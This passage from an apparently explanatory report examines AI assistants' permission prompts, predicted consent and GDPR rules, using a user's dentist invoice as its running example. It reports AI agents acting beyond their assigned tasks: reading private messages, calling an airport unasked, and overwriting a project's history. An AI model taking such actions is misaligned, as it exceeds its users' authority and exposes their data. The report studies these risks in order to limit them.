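| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organizing those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

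Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as with the plain prompt, so a hundred decisions would take 55 minutes. Better prompts might help less in everyday use, because Maya would rarely face so many unsafe requests in a row, and nobody in the experiment judged enough of them to grow very tired.

People also approve actions they understand but did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of mail, appointments and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, and plain-language prompts described each one. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Of this group, 88% let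 the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it read private messages. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller might welcome a call to the airport that she hadn't thought to request, in which case her approval extends her original instruction. Yan counts the call as overreach because the assigned task did not require it. Nobody can tell from the click alone whether a user considered the action and wanted it or approved it without thinking.

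Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them, and blocked fewer such actions overall than the people who had set no rules. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Setting rules may have made people feel safer, though the study was not designed to test that.

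### Predicting what the user would say

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that users who face repeated requests are likely to approve them so they can get on with their work. Software can reduce the number of requests by predicting the user's answer and asking only when it is unsure.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, first studied how people decide what data an AI agent may access. They asked 205 participants in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant in scenarios covering eight areas, including health, finance, travel and work. For each item of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of the 20 permission questions included data that the task did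 not need, and the researchers warned participants that the agent might collect too much.

In this study, over-permissioning means allowing access to data that a task does not need, and under-permissioning means refusing access to data that it does need. No participant avoided both kinds of error, and only 3% never over-permissioned. When people mistakenly thought a task needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly recognized that the task didn't need it, they still shared it about 38% of the time.

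When participants allowed less access than a task required, they mostly withheld sensitive information. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of the cases where the task required them. However, the researchers decided what each task required, so some of these refusals may have been deliberate, since a person can reasonably prefer to do without a service that requires her Social Security number.

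The researchers then built a system to predict people's choices. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, age, education, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. It also uses collaborative filtering, a technique common in product recommendations, to find people who have made similar choices, and gives the language model their likely answers as further examples.

The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Users allowed access in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always allowed access would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program, though it correctly predicted most refusals. With decisions from one to four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

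A privacy questionnaire would probably be a poor substitute for this history. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models were given people's attitudes and experience but not their past decisions, and the best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Each question had four or more levels of agreement, so this figure is not directly comparable with 66.9%. But people's stated privacy attitudes were often a poorer guide than their previous experience with AI. Maya might say that she cares a lot about privacy and still share her calendar with every app that requests access.

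Overall accuracy treats wrongly allowing access and wrongly refusing it as equally bad. The error rates that Wu and colleagues report would produce roughly these results for 1,000 decisions:

| | Model allows | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| User would allow | 591 | 102 |
| User would refuse | 47 | 260 |

Precision is the share of the model's "allow" decisions that the user would have made herself. Here it is about 93% (591 of 638), but the model also allows about 15% (47 of 307) of the requests she would have refused.

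If the model wrongly refuses access, Maya may have to answer a question or finish a task herself. If it wrongly allows access, it may send her medical details to a company she wanted to keep them from, and she can't take them back. With precision of 93%, about one in 14 automatic approvals is wrong. Skipping the question is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong approval is, on average, less than 14 times as bad as an interruption, which might be true for her taste in films but would not be for her medical records.

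The researchers can raise the model's accuracy to 94.4% by using only its most confident predictions, but coverage, the share of requests that the model decides, then falls to 25.9%. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would decide 259 and get about 14 of them wrong. Maya would still have to answer the other 741.

These accuracy figures also leave out many of the harder cases, because Wu and colleagues tested the model only on data that participants had chosen to share always or never. On average, participants gave one of those two answers less than half the time. Otherwise, they wanted the assistant to ask again.

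Training a model on real clicks would add another problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their use of AI agents. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue. If Maya approved her last 40 prompts without reading them, a model trained on those clicks would predict that she wanted to approve the next one too.

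### Whether a predicted decision is consent

Some products already decide for the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". In October 2026, the company announced that automated checks would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. Anthropic's classifier checks whether the user's messages authorize an action and how dangerous the action is. Unlike the model that Wu and colleagues built, it does not learn each person's habits.

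The best argument against calling such decisions consent is that consent is something a person does. If a neighbour knows that Maya always lends out her ladder, he should still ask before taking it. She might need it that day, or might refuse for no particular reason, and asking gives her the chance to say no. Software that acts on a prediction of her answer takes that chance away, even if the prediction is correct. If it uses collaborative filtering, it might also release her data partly because strangers had released theirs.

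People often authorize decisions that they will never see. Someone who hires a secretary and tells him to use his judgment about routine mail has consented to the arrangement without approving each letter. Similarly, if a user knowingly turns on a predictive system, sets limits and can overrule it, that consent covers the system's decisions. Those decisions may also reflect the user's wishes better than hurried answers to repeated prompts would, if the system learned from choices the user made carefully.

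The comparison with a secretary is persuasive only if Maya has actually delegated the decision. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", which suggests that many people are reluctant to delegate. But 83% of participants in the study by Wu and colleagues let the assistant share some necessary data automatically at least once, so people will delegate some decisions. A default setting that Maya has never noticed is much weaker evidence that she has delegated anything.

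Delegation also has limits that software may misread. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if Maya asked her assistant to "sort out the dentist's bill", it might treat that as permission to pay.

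Predicted decisions are better understood as delegated judgment than as consent to each action. Maya can reasonably delegate decisions about low-risk data she has shared before. For a new recipient or an action she cannot undo, a prediction from her past choices is a poor substitute for asking her. Data-protection law has its own tests of consent, which a prediction might fail even if Maya were happy with it.

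### The consent dilemma

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that better prompts cannot solve the underlying problem. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he criticizes the approach in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. A person's consent can then justify almost any use, even though that consent is often not meaningful. The law could instead forbid some uses regardless of what people want, but that would deny them the freedom to choose. Solove calls this the consent dilemma.

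Part of Solove's argument is that people face too many privacy decisions. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* summarizes his view that managing one's privacy is an endless task that "does not scale". Even a perfectly rational person could not do it thoroughly, so failing to do it does not show that she doesn't care about privacy. On this view, the people in the study by Balash and colleagues who never reviewed their connected apps may have been using their time sensibly.

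Solove also argues that people need to assess the cumulative harm of sharing data, but consent usually deals with one decision at a time. An appointment, a pharmacy receipt and a message to a relative might each reveal little, but an assistant that reads all three could infer an illness. The auditor example from Hossain and colleagues is similar in that no single step looks wrong.

One reply is that better design can make consent more meaningful, and fuller prompts did reduce unsafe approvals by more than half in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. But they also slowed each decision, which doesn't help someone who already has too many to make. Automated prediction could reduce the number of decisions, but the model that Wu and colleagues built evaluates each request separately, so it could approve a series of disclosures that Maya would have refused if she had seen them together.

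A second reply in favor of individual choice is that if many people want different things for good reasons, taking the choice away from them does real harm. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials and employment details, so a single rule would override the wishes of nearly half of them. They agreed much more about their music listening history, where a common rule would do little harm.

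The objection also applies more strongly to some decisions than to others. If Maya's assistant shows her a reply to her dentist and asks whether to send it, she knows nearly everything she needs to decide. On the consent screen, she has to judge years of possible uses, most of which nobody has thought of yet. The objection is a reason to rely less on broad, open-ended consent, but it does not show that consent to a specific, important action is worthless.

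In the later *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) tries to keep consent while reducing what it can justify. He borrows the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's observation that consent works "moral magic" by making otherwise wrongful acts legitimate, but considers most privacy consent a fiction that does not deserve such power. He would let it authorize only "a very restricted and weak license to use data" and would place further limits on the organizations that collect and use the data.

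Under that approach, Maya's click could allow the assistant to look for her invoice, but it would not justify building a profile of her sister's health from messages that turned up in the search. However, someone else has to set the limits, and they will not suit everyone. Maya might want the assistant to remember her sister's illness so that it can remind her to call after each hospital appointment. A rule strict enough to protect people who click without reading could prevent that too.

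## When data-protection law treats the user's agreement as consent

Developers call the page with the Allow button a consent screen, but European law uses "consent" in a different sense, for one of the grounds on which a company may process personal data. When Maya clicks Allow, she permits Google to issue a token to her assistant. Whether she has also consented in the legal sense depends on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The UK kept a close copy of it after leaving the EU.

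Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under Article 6, and a controller needs only one. A company might therefore handle Maya's mail lawfully without her consent. It might also hold a working token but have no legal basis for using it.

### Maya's click against the tests

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove consent and to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Pre-ticked boxes and bundled consent do not count, according to ISW Legal's summary, *Article 7 Conditions for consent*.

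Clicking Allow most easily meets the requirement that consent be unambiguous, because the user has to act. Software that predicts Maya's answer would not meet this requirement, however accurate the prediction, because she has said and done nothing. A similar problem arises when her assistant encounters a cookie banner or a sign-up form while working on the web. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, accepts that outside services may ask for consent through their own interfaces, but does not accept that an agent may give it automatically without some control.

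Informed consent requires more information than Google's screen provides. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that this information must include at least the controller's identity, the purpose of each operation, the kinds of data and the right to withdraw. Google's screen doesn't cover purposes, so the assistant company must explain them, preferably on a page Maya sees before it sends her to Google. People can understand a scope, as participants in the OAuthHub study did, and still not know what the company will do with their mail.

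The requirement that consent be specific is the hardest for a general assistant to meet. Suppose the company wants to answer Maya's requests, remember facts from her mail for later conversations, and train its models. These are separate purposes, and one click on Allow doesn't let her choose differently for each. Google's checkboxes don't help, because they separate kinds of access, such as mail and calendars, rather than purposes. The company could add its own switches for memory and training, and leave both off until Maya turns them on.

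Whether Maya agrees freely depends partly on what else she must accept. Under Article 7(4), regulators and courts must look closely at any service that requires consent to processing it does not need. ChatGPT's all-or-nothing Gmail permissions are an example, because they include sending mail, which Maya's request does not require. The company cannot defend this by pointing to a competitor's equivalent service, because only access to the service in question counts, according to datenrecht.ch's summary of the EDPB's guidelines.

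The company could better answer that Maya can keep using the assistant without connecting her mailbox and paste in the invoice herself. If refusing is only less convenient for her, her agreement to wider scopes may still be freely given. That answer would be much weaker if the company made model training a condition of connecting the mailbox, since the assistant can find an invoice without being trained on it. It would also be weak at work, because an employee can hardly refuse when her manager tells her to connect her mailbox. The EDPB considers employees' consent problematic in most cases for this reason.

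Withdrawal is easier to get right. If the Disconnect button is where the Connect button used to be, Maya can withdraw her consent about as easily as she gave it. Making her find a page deep in her Google account settings would be harder to defend. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, and revoking the token only prevents new requests. The company still has the messages the assistant already retrieved, but Maya can demand their deletion under Article 17 if the company relied on her consent and has no other legal ground for keeping them.

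The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. The EDPB says that how long consent lasts depends on the context and on what the person expected, and it recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals. If the processing changes considerably, the old consent no longer covers it. A company that added a major feature might therefore need to ask Maya again, even though her existing token would still work.

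The company would also need to prove what Maya had agreed to. Her click on Allow is, alone, good evidence that she acted deliberately, but it doesn't reliably show what she thought she was agreeing to. Google's record of the grant omits the purposes the company described at the time, so a careful company would keep its own copy of the wording and her choices. The click can form part of valid consent if the company has that record, gave a clear explanation and offered separate choices.

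### When the company does not need her consent

The company behind a consumer assistant often has a more suitable legal basis than consent. Article 6(1)(b) allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Maya has accepted the company's terms, and the service includes looking things up in her mail. The assistant cannot find her invoice without searching her mailbox and reading the results. If the company relies on the contract, her click on Allow is a security step that shows the account provider she approved the connection, and it does not have to meet the tests for consent.

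In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing is "necessary" for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to that contract. Processing that is merely useful does not qualify, even if the contract mentions it. The court doubted that a social network needed to personalize its content, since it could offer an equivalent service without doing so.

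Reading the invoice would pass that test, but training a model on it almost certainly would not. Memory is harder to classify. If Maya signed up for an assistant that remembers things, storing her dentist's name may be part of what she bought, but scanning ten years of mail to build a picture of her habits probably isn't. The same goes for reading new messages overnight to prepare suggestions she never requested.

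The choice of legal basis affects what Maya can do later. If the company relies on consent, she can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. If it relies on the contract, she would have to stop using the feature or end the contract. The company might also rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). It would then have to weigh those interests against hers, and she would have a right to object. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company cannot claim consent and then switch to another basis when the consent turns out to be invalid.

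The contract basis arguably gives too much power to whoever drafts the contract. A company could describe its service so broadly that almost any use of Maya's mail appears necessary. The Court of Justice limits this by testing what the service really requires, but the test works better for a narrow product than for one marketed as able to do anything.

### The invoice as health data

The contract does not cover everything the assistant reads. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of its own exceptions applies. Those exceptions do not include necessity for a contract. For a consumer assistant, explicit consent will usually be the only one that fits.

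Maya's request probably falls under this rule from the start. The GDPR's definition of health data includes information about health care that reveals something about a person's condition, as an invoice for a root canal does. In 2024 the Court of Justice interpreted the category broadly, holding that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription.

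The Meta judgment also matters for mailboxes, which mix sensitive and ordinary data more than most collections do. The court said that when a company collects both kinds in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. This gives a company offering an assistant a legal reason to use the mailbox provider's search and fetch a few matches rather than copy the entire mailbox to its own servers. The company would need an Article 9 exception for the whole copy, while fetching a few matches leaves it far less sensitive data to account for.

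Explicit consent requires an express statement. The EDPB suggests that a person might give one online by filling in a form, sending an email or confirming in two steps. A button beside a sentence such as "I agree that the assistant may read health information in my mail" could also be enough, but Google's screen contains no such sentence.

Maya's instruction might come closer to explicit consent than her click did. She asked the assistant in writing to find her dentist's invoice, which identified both the document and the purpose. If the company had already told her who would process the invoice and how, one could reasonably argue that the instruction completed her explicit consent. The argument does not extend to other health documents the search returns, such as a hospital letter that mentions the same dentist. She may not have expected the assistant to open that letter, and her request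 for the invoice was not an express statement about it.

### Purpose and minimal access

Article 5 applies whichever legal basis the company chooses. Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires the company to collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, limits the data to what those purposes require. The second rule depends on the first, because the company can't determine how much data is necessary until it has specified what the data are for.

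General assistants fit badly with this scheme. In 2013 the regulators' group that preceded the EDPB gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose too vague to count as specific, and "helping you with your mail" is nearly as vague. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, warned of new risks in its January 2026 report on agents, including that organizations will define purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks and that agents will process more personal information than an instruction requires.

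One way to reconcile the rules with the product is to treat each instruction as setting its own purpose within a general framework the company has explained. The purpose of connecting the account would be to carry out Maya's requests, and the purpose of a particular search would be to find one invoice. Minimisation would then apply to each task, so searching for an invoice could not justify reading every letter from her bank.

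The AEPD illustrates minimisation with an organization that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which would expose everyone else on it, or ask the organizer about that one name. The AEPD notes that the choice is the same whether a person or an agent does the work. Similarly, an assistant could search a mailbox through the provider, which is like asking the organizer, or copy the mailbox first, which is like downloading the list.

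These rules govern what a company does with data rather than what its token would let it do. Article 25(2), on data protection by default, comes closest to regulating the token itself. It requires the controller, by default, to process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the data's "accessibility". A token with the gmail.modify scope makes an entire mailbox accessible, even if the assistant opens only one message.

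On this reading, a company that can answer questions about mail with gmail.readonly should not ask every new user for permission to send mail. It should connect a user's documents only when she wants something from them, and request ongoing access only for ongoing tasks. She could still choose wider access later, because Article 25(2) concerns the starting position.

There are two arguments against reading so much into the article. First, its example of accessibility is data that become available by default to an indefinite number of people, which is very different from one company holding a token. Second, the assistant's maker arguably does not process messages that the assistant has never fetched. The second objection is serious, but it leaves unclear why the article mentions accessibility separately from collection.

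The other argument is that gmail.modify is necessary for a product that the company describes as reading, writing and organizing mail. The reply is that Article 25(2) refers to "each specific purpose", and a bundle of functions that Maya may never use is not one specific purpose. The outcome therefore depends largely on how finely a regulator divides the product. Even a strict regulator would face a practical limit, because an assistant company can choose the narrowest scope Google offers but can't create one that covers a single invoice.

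Breaches of Article 25 carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for breaches of Article 5, so a regulator would have reason to rely on its minimisation principle as well.

### Who has to comply

These duties fall mainly on the controller. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The companies' roles can depend on the kind of account Maya connects.

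| Party | Personal account | Work account |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Usually outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity | Acts for her employer |
| Assistant company | Usually a controller | Usually a processor; a controller for any purposes of its own |
| Account provider | Usually a controller of the mail service | Usually a processor for the employer |
| Maker of another connected tool | A controller if it decides how to use the data | A processor if it only performs the employer's task; otherwise a controller |
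| Employer | No role | Controller |

An assistant company is a controller for at least part of the processing on a personal account, because it designs the product, chooses how long to keep retrieved data and decides whether to build a memory from them. It cannot avoid that role by arguing that it merely follows the user's instructions. The user's household exemption does not protect the company either, because according to the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to those who provide the means for household processing.

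At work, the employer decides whether staff may use the assistant and for what. The employer needs its own legal basis and a contract that binds the assistant company to the employer's instructions, and an employee's click on Allow cannot supply either. If the assistant company trained its models on the employer's mail for its own benefit, it would become a controller for that training and need its own legal basis.

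The AEPD looks at what each connected tool receives. A service that gives an agent its opening hours without learning who wanted them has no data-protection role. A service that receives personal data only to perform part of the organization's task is a processor. A car-rental agency that supplies an employee's billing details remains a separate controller. By the same reasoning, a service that translates Maya's invoice into English for her employer would be a processor, and her dentist's booking system would be a controller.

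The AEPD expects the controller to map these flows and identify everyone's role before it uses an agent. A company with a fixed set of tools can do this, but it is much harder when the agent picks tools as it works. The ICO's list of new risks begins with uncertainty about roles along the supply chain.

### What regulators said about agents in 2026

The ICO's report offers early thinking and is not binding. According to Inside Privacy, it states that it is not guidance. Its firmest point is that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It also says that an agent's design affects how the law applies. Its examples of poor design include systems with no clear purpose and systems connected to databases their tasks don't need. Maya's assistant would fit the second description if it could open her documents while looking for an invoice in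 her mail.

The AEPD's guidance is far more detailed, but it addresses organizations and expressly excludes domestic use of agents, so it applies more directly to Maya's employer than to Maya at home. It makes least privilege the basic principle for managing agents' access and recommends time-limited credentials. For processing that relies on consent, it suggests letting people choose separately by category of data, type of processing and recipient, and change their choices at any time. Google's screen would need to offer roughly the same options for a click on Allow to serve as specific consent.

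It also adopts the "Rule of 2", a security rule that began with web browsers and that Meta, among others, has adapted for agents. An agent should not combine all three of the following without supervision or other safeguards:

- It processes input that nobody has checked, such as incoming mail.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It can take actions automatically.

The AEPD gives an agent that answers email by itself as an example of one that organizations should not allow, because it has all three properties. Maya's assistant would also have all three if it could send messages without asking her. Requiring her approval before each message would make it comply with the rule, although people often approve prompts without much thought. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, and an agent that follows it could still breach the GDPR by collecting too much personal data.

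The EDPB's main contribution in 2026 to the rules discussed here concerned a proposed reform of the GDPR. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has dealt directly with companies over agents' access to private messages, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the reform, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the national governments' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on a final text could begin only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position. On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), written for the German news site Netzpolitik, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing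 rules still apply.

The main changes White describes do not alter the tests for consent, but they could make consent less important. The governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which the EDPB had also opposed. They supported clarifying the legal ground for using personal data in AI and adding exceptions, with safeguards, for sensitive data in AI training.

That legal ground is legitimate interest. A discussion note from the Council of the EU describes the Commission's version as covering the development and operation of AI systems. "Operation" could include an assistant that reads a mailbox, so a company might no longer need to show that Maya had consented to each use or that the use was necessary for its contract with her.

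noyb, the campaign group founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems, considers this a disaster. Its *AI*, published on 23 October, says that the governments' text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and allow companies' profits to override people's rights. It acknowledges that the text mentions the right to object and organizational safeguards, but points out that both would apply anyway. This is an opponent's reading of a draft, and Parliament may change the wording. But if noyb is right about its effect, purpose limitation and Article 25 would have to impose many of the limits on processing that consent and contract impose now.

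### Open banking as a model

The EU has already regulated delegated access to bank accounts in detail, in its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. The directive lets customers give licensed companies access to their payment accounts, for example so that a budgeting app can show balances from several banks. The app needs the customer's explicit consent. It may access only the accounts she designates and their transactions, and may use the data only for the service she explicitly requested.

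PSD2 and the GDPR both use the term "explicit consent", but with different meanings. The EDPB's Guidelines 06/2020 interpret PSD2's version as an additional contractual requirement. The customer must know which data the app will use and for what purpose, and must explicitly agree to terms set apart from the rest of the contract. The app's main legal basis under the GDPR is still necessity for the contract. Assistants could work the same way: Maya's click would authorize access, separate rules would limit its use, and each would still work if the other were flawed.

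PSD2's technical standards also limit continuing access. At first, a bank could let an app read an account for 90 days before the customer had to authenticate with the bank again. The EU extended this to 180 days in 2023 because frequent interruptions were causing people to abandon services they wanted. The UK instead made apps ask customers to reconfirm their consent every 90 days, without sending them back to the bank. Under the EU standards, an app can check an account no more than four times a day when the customer isn't actively using it, unless the customer and the bank agree to more.

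The United States came close to a similar system. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule on how apps could obtain that data for them. An app could collect, use and keep only what was reasonably necessary for the product the consumer had requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data did not count as part of that product. An authorization would last at most a year, after which the app would have to obtain a new one or stop collecting data.

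| | PSD2 | CFPB's 2024 rule | Maya's Gmail connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | Accounts the customer designates | What the requested product reasonably needs | Everything the scope covers |
| Other uses of the data | Forbidden | Forbidden, with advertising and sale named | Not limited by the grant |
| Renewal | At least every 180 days | Every year | None while the token stays in use |
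| Access in her absence | Four times a day, unless agreed otherwise | No fixed number | Not limited by the grant |

The two banking models differ in legal force. PSD2's rules remain in effect until a new Payment Services Regulation begins to apply. The EU's institutions reached a provisional agreement on that regulation in November 2025. The Commission's original proposal included a dashboard at the bank where customers could see and withdraw the permissions they had given. Banks challenged the American rule in court before they had to comply with it, and the CFPB decided to reconsider it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while it did so.

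Some of these limits would transfer easily to mail. An account provider could end an assistant's access after 180 days, or cap how often it reads the mailbox while Maya is away, without having to understand any messages. A ban on secondary use would also make sense, though it would need careful drafting. The American rule allowed uses reasonably necessary to improve the requested product, and an assistant company might argue that this included training its model on Maya's mail.

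Open banking's practice of having users designate accounts is harder to copy. A bank account contains a limited range of information in a standard form, and a budgeting app has a fixed purpose. If Maya designated her mailbox, that would do almost nothing to narrow the information covered or how it could be used. Renewal requirements in open banking also led customers to drop out, so UK and EU regulators relaxed them.

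### Where no general consent rule exists

The United States has no general federal law that requires a company to have consent or another legal basis before it processes personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can, however, act against unfair or deceptive practices. If an assistant company promised to read only what a request needed and then copied whole mailboxes, the commission could treat that as deception. A deception case would be harder to bring against a company that had promised little. The federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA bind Maya's dentist but generally not an assistant that reads the invoice in her personal mail.

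State laws fill some of the gap. California mostly lets people opt out of certain uses of their data, such as its sale, but it also requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company processes sensitive data, including some health data. Maryland limits the collection of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary for a product the consumer requests, even if she would agree to more. For Maya's invoice, Maryland's rule comes closer to requiring minimal access than anything in federal law.

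## People whose messages are read without their agreement

Maya's search for "dentist" also returns a message from her friend Daniel, who writes that his dentist found a lump in his mouth and that he is waiting for biopsy results. Under the GDPR, consent must come from the person the data are about. Maya can agree to let the assistant read her own information, but she can't consent for Daniel or for her own dentist, whose invoice may include his name and bank details.

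The company behind the assistant could read Daniel's message while carrying out a task for Maya, or it could use the message to train a model. Training is very different because it would use his words to develop a product for strangers, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

### What the Irish regulator decided

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for many global technology companies. In its statement of 4 December 2026, it said that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of a person's most private data. It was also concerned about people in Daniel's position, who probably don't know that a correspondent uses an agent or that the agent might process their data.

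Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says that it breaches the GDPR. It does allow companies to train on health data and other special categories of data, but only if they comply fully with the GDPR.

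The Data Protection Commission has ruled out training on private messages, but it had earlier dealt differently with less private material. Its *DPC statement on Meta AI* describes Meta's plan to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, which the company paused in June 2024 after the regulator raised concerns. Meta went ahead the following year with changes. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the regulator identified risks and made recommendations.

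The December statement does not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* noted, or the GDPR article that the training would breach. It also isn't a formal decision that a court has reviewed.

It may be hard to tell which data the commitments cover. If Maya asks what Daniel wrote, the assistant's answer puts information about his biopsy into her chat history, and many companies train on chats. The regulator's description of data extracted through an agent seems to cover that answer. It is less clear whether the commitments would cover Daniel's message if Maya pasted it into the chat herself.

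The DPC also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training. That helps Maya, but Daniel may have no account with the company and so no setting to change.

The statement covers only training. The DPC says it will continue to assess other questions about agents with its European counterparts. The general rules still determine whether an assistant may read Daniel's message while looking for an invoice.

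### The household exemption

Because of the GDPR's household exemption, Maya needs no legal basis to keep Daniel's message, search for it or read it aloud to her husband. The law's introductory text gives private correspondence and address lists as examples of exempt activity.

The exemption has limits even for individuals. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. In 2014, the court refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Maya could lose the exemption if she had her assistant post news of Daniel's biopsy publicly, or if she used the mailbox for her business.

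The exemption does not protect the assistant company, which is usually a controller itself. If the company were only Maya's processor, Daniel would have no controller to answer his questions or delete his data, because Maya is exempt.

If Maya instead ran a model on her own computer, no assistant company would receive Daniel's message, and the exemption would probably cover everything the assistant did with it for her private purposes.

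### Legitimate interests and silent parties

Daniel has no contract with the assistant company, so the company can't use Maya's contract as its legal basis for processing his data. Its most plausible basis is legitimate interests, which requires that the company have a legitimate interest, that the processing be necessary for that interest, and that Daniel's interests and rights not outweigh it.

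Carrying out Maya's request is a legitimate interest. Whether the assistant needs to read Daniel's messages to do it depends on how it searches. Gmail lets a program fetch a message's headers before its text, so the assistant could check the senders and subject lines first. If those show that a message is a personal note from Daniel, the assistant has little reason to open it. Opening the message briefly to rule it out would be easier to defend if he had written "Dentist" in the subject line.

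The balance depends heavily on what Daniel could reasonably expect. He probably expects Maya's mail program to index and display what he sends. He is less likely to expect another company to store a summary of his biopsy for use in later conversations. The company must do this weighing itself, but regulators can check it. An Irish commissioner said in April that the authority could review how AI companies apply the test to training (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

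European regulators have considered a similar problem with bank accounts. If Daniel sends Maya money, her budgeting app receives his account number and the amount, though he has never used the app. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020* (2020) call this "silent party data". They allow an app to process such data under its legitimate interest in performing its contract with the user, provided it stays within the silent party's reasonable expectations and applies safeguards.

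The EDPB does not allow the app to reuse the data for other purposes, such as marketing, unless EU or national law provides for it. It also rules out asking the silent party for consent, because the company would have to process his data to ask and has no legal basis for doing that.

The EDPB notes that the silent party has no relationship with the company, cannot expect the reuse and may not even know which company has his data. It adds that the company needs the data only to serve someone else. These reasons apply at least as strongly to Daniel's message, and they support the Irish regulator's position on training. But the EDPB also relied on payment law, which expressly bans secondary use, and no equivalent law covers mail.

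Bank data are also easier to trim than email. In the EDPB's example, a user wants an overview of two months' spending and ticks the details she needs, such as amounts, dates and recipients' names. The app then doesn't request account numbers or payment descriptions. A mailbox has no separate field for illness, so Daniel's diagnosis might be in the same paragraph as a dinner invitation Maya asked the assistant to put in her calendar.

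### Daniel's illness

Processing health data on the basis of a legitimate interest also requires an exception under Article 9. The EDPB concluded that payment apps would generally need explicit consent unless a specific law allowed the processing in the public interest. Daniel has not given this consent. Where no exception applies, the EDPB suggests technical measures that keep silent parties' sensitive data away from the app.

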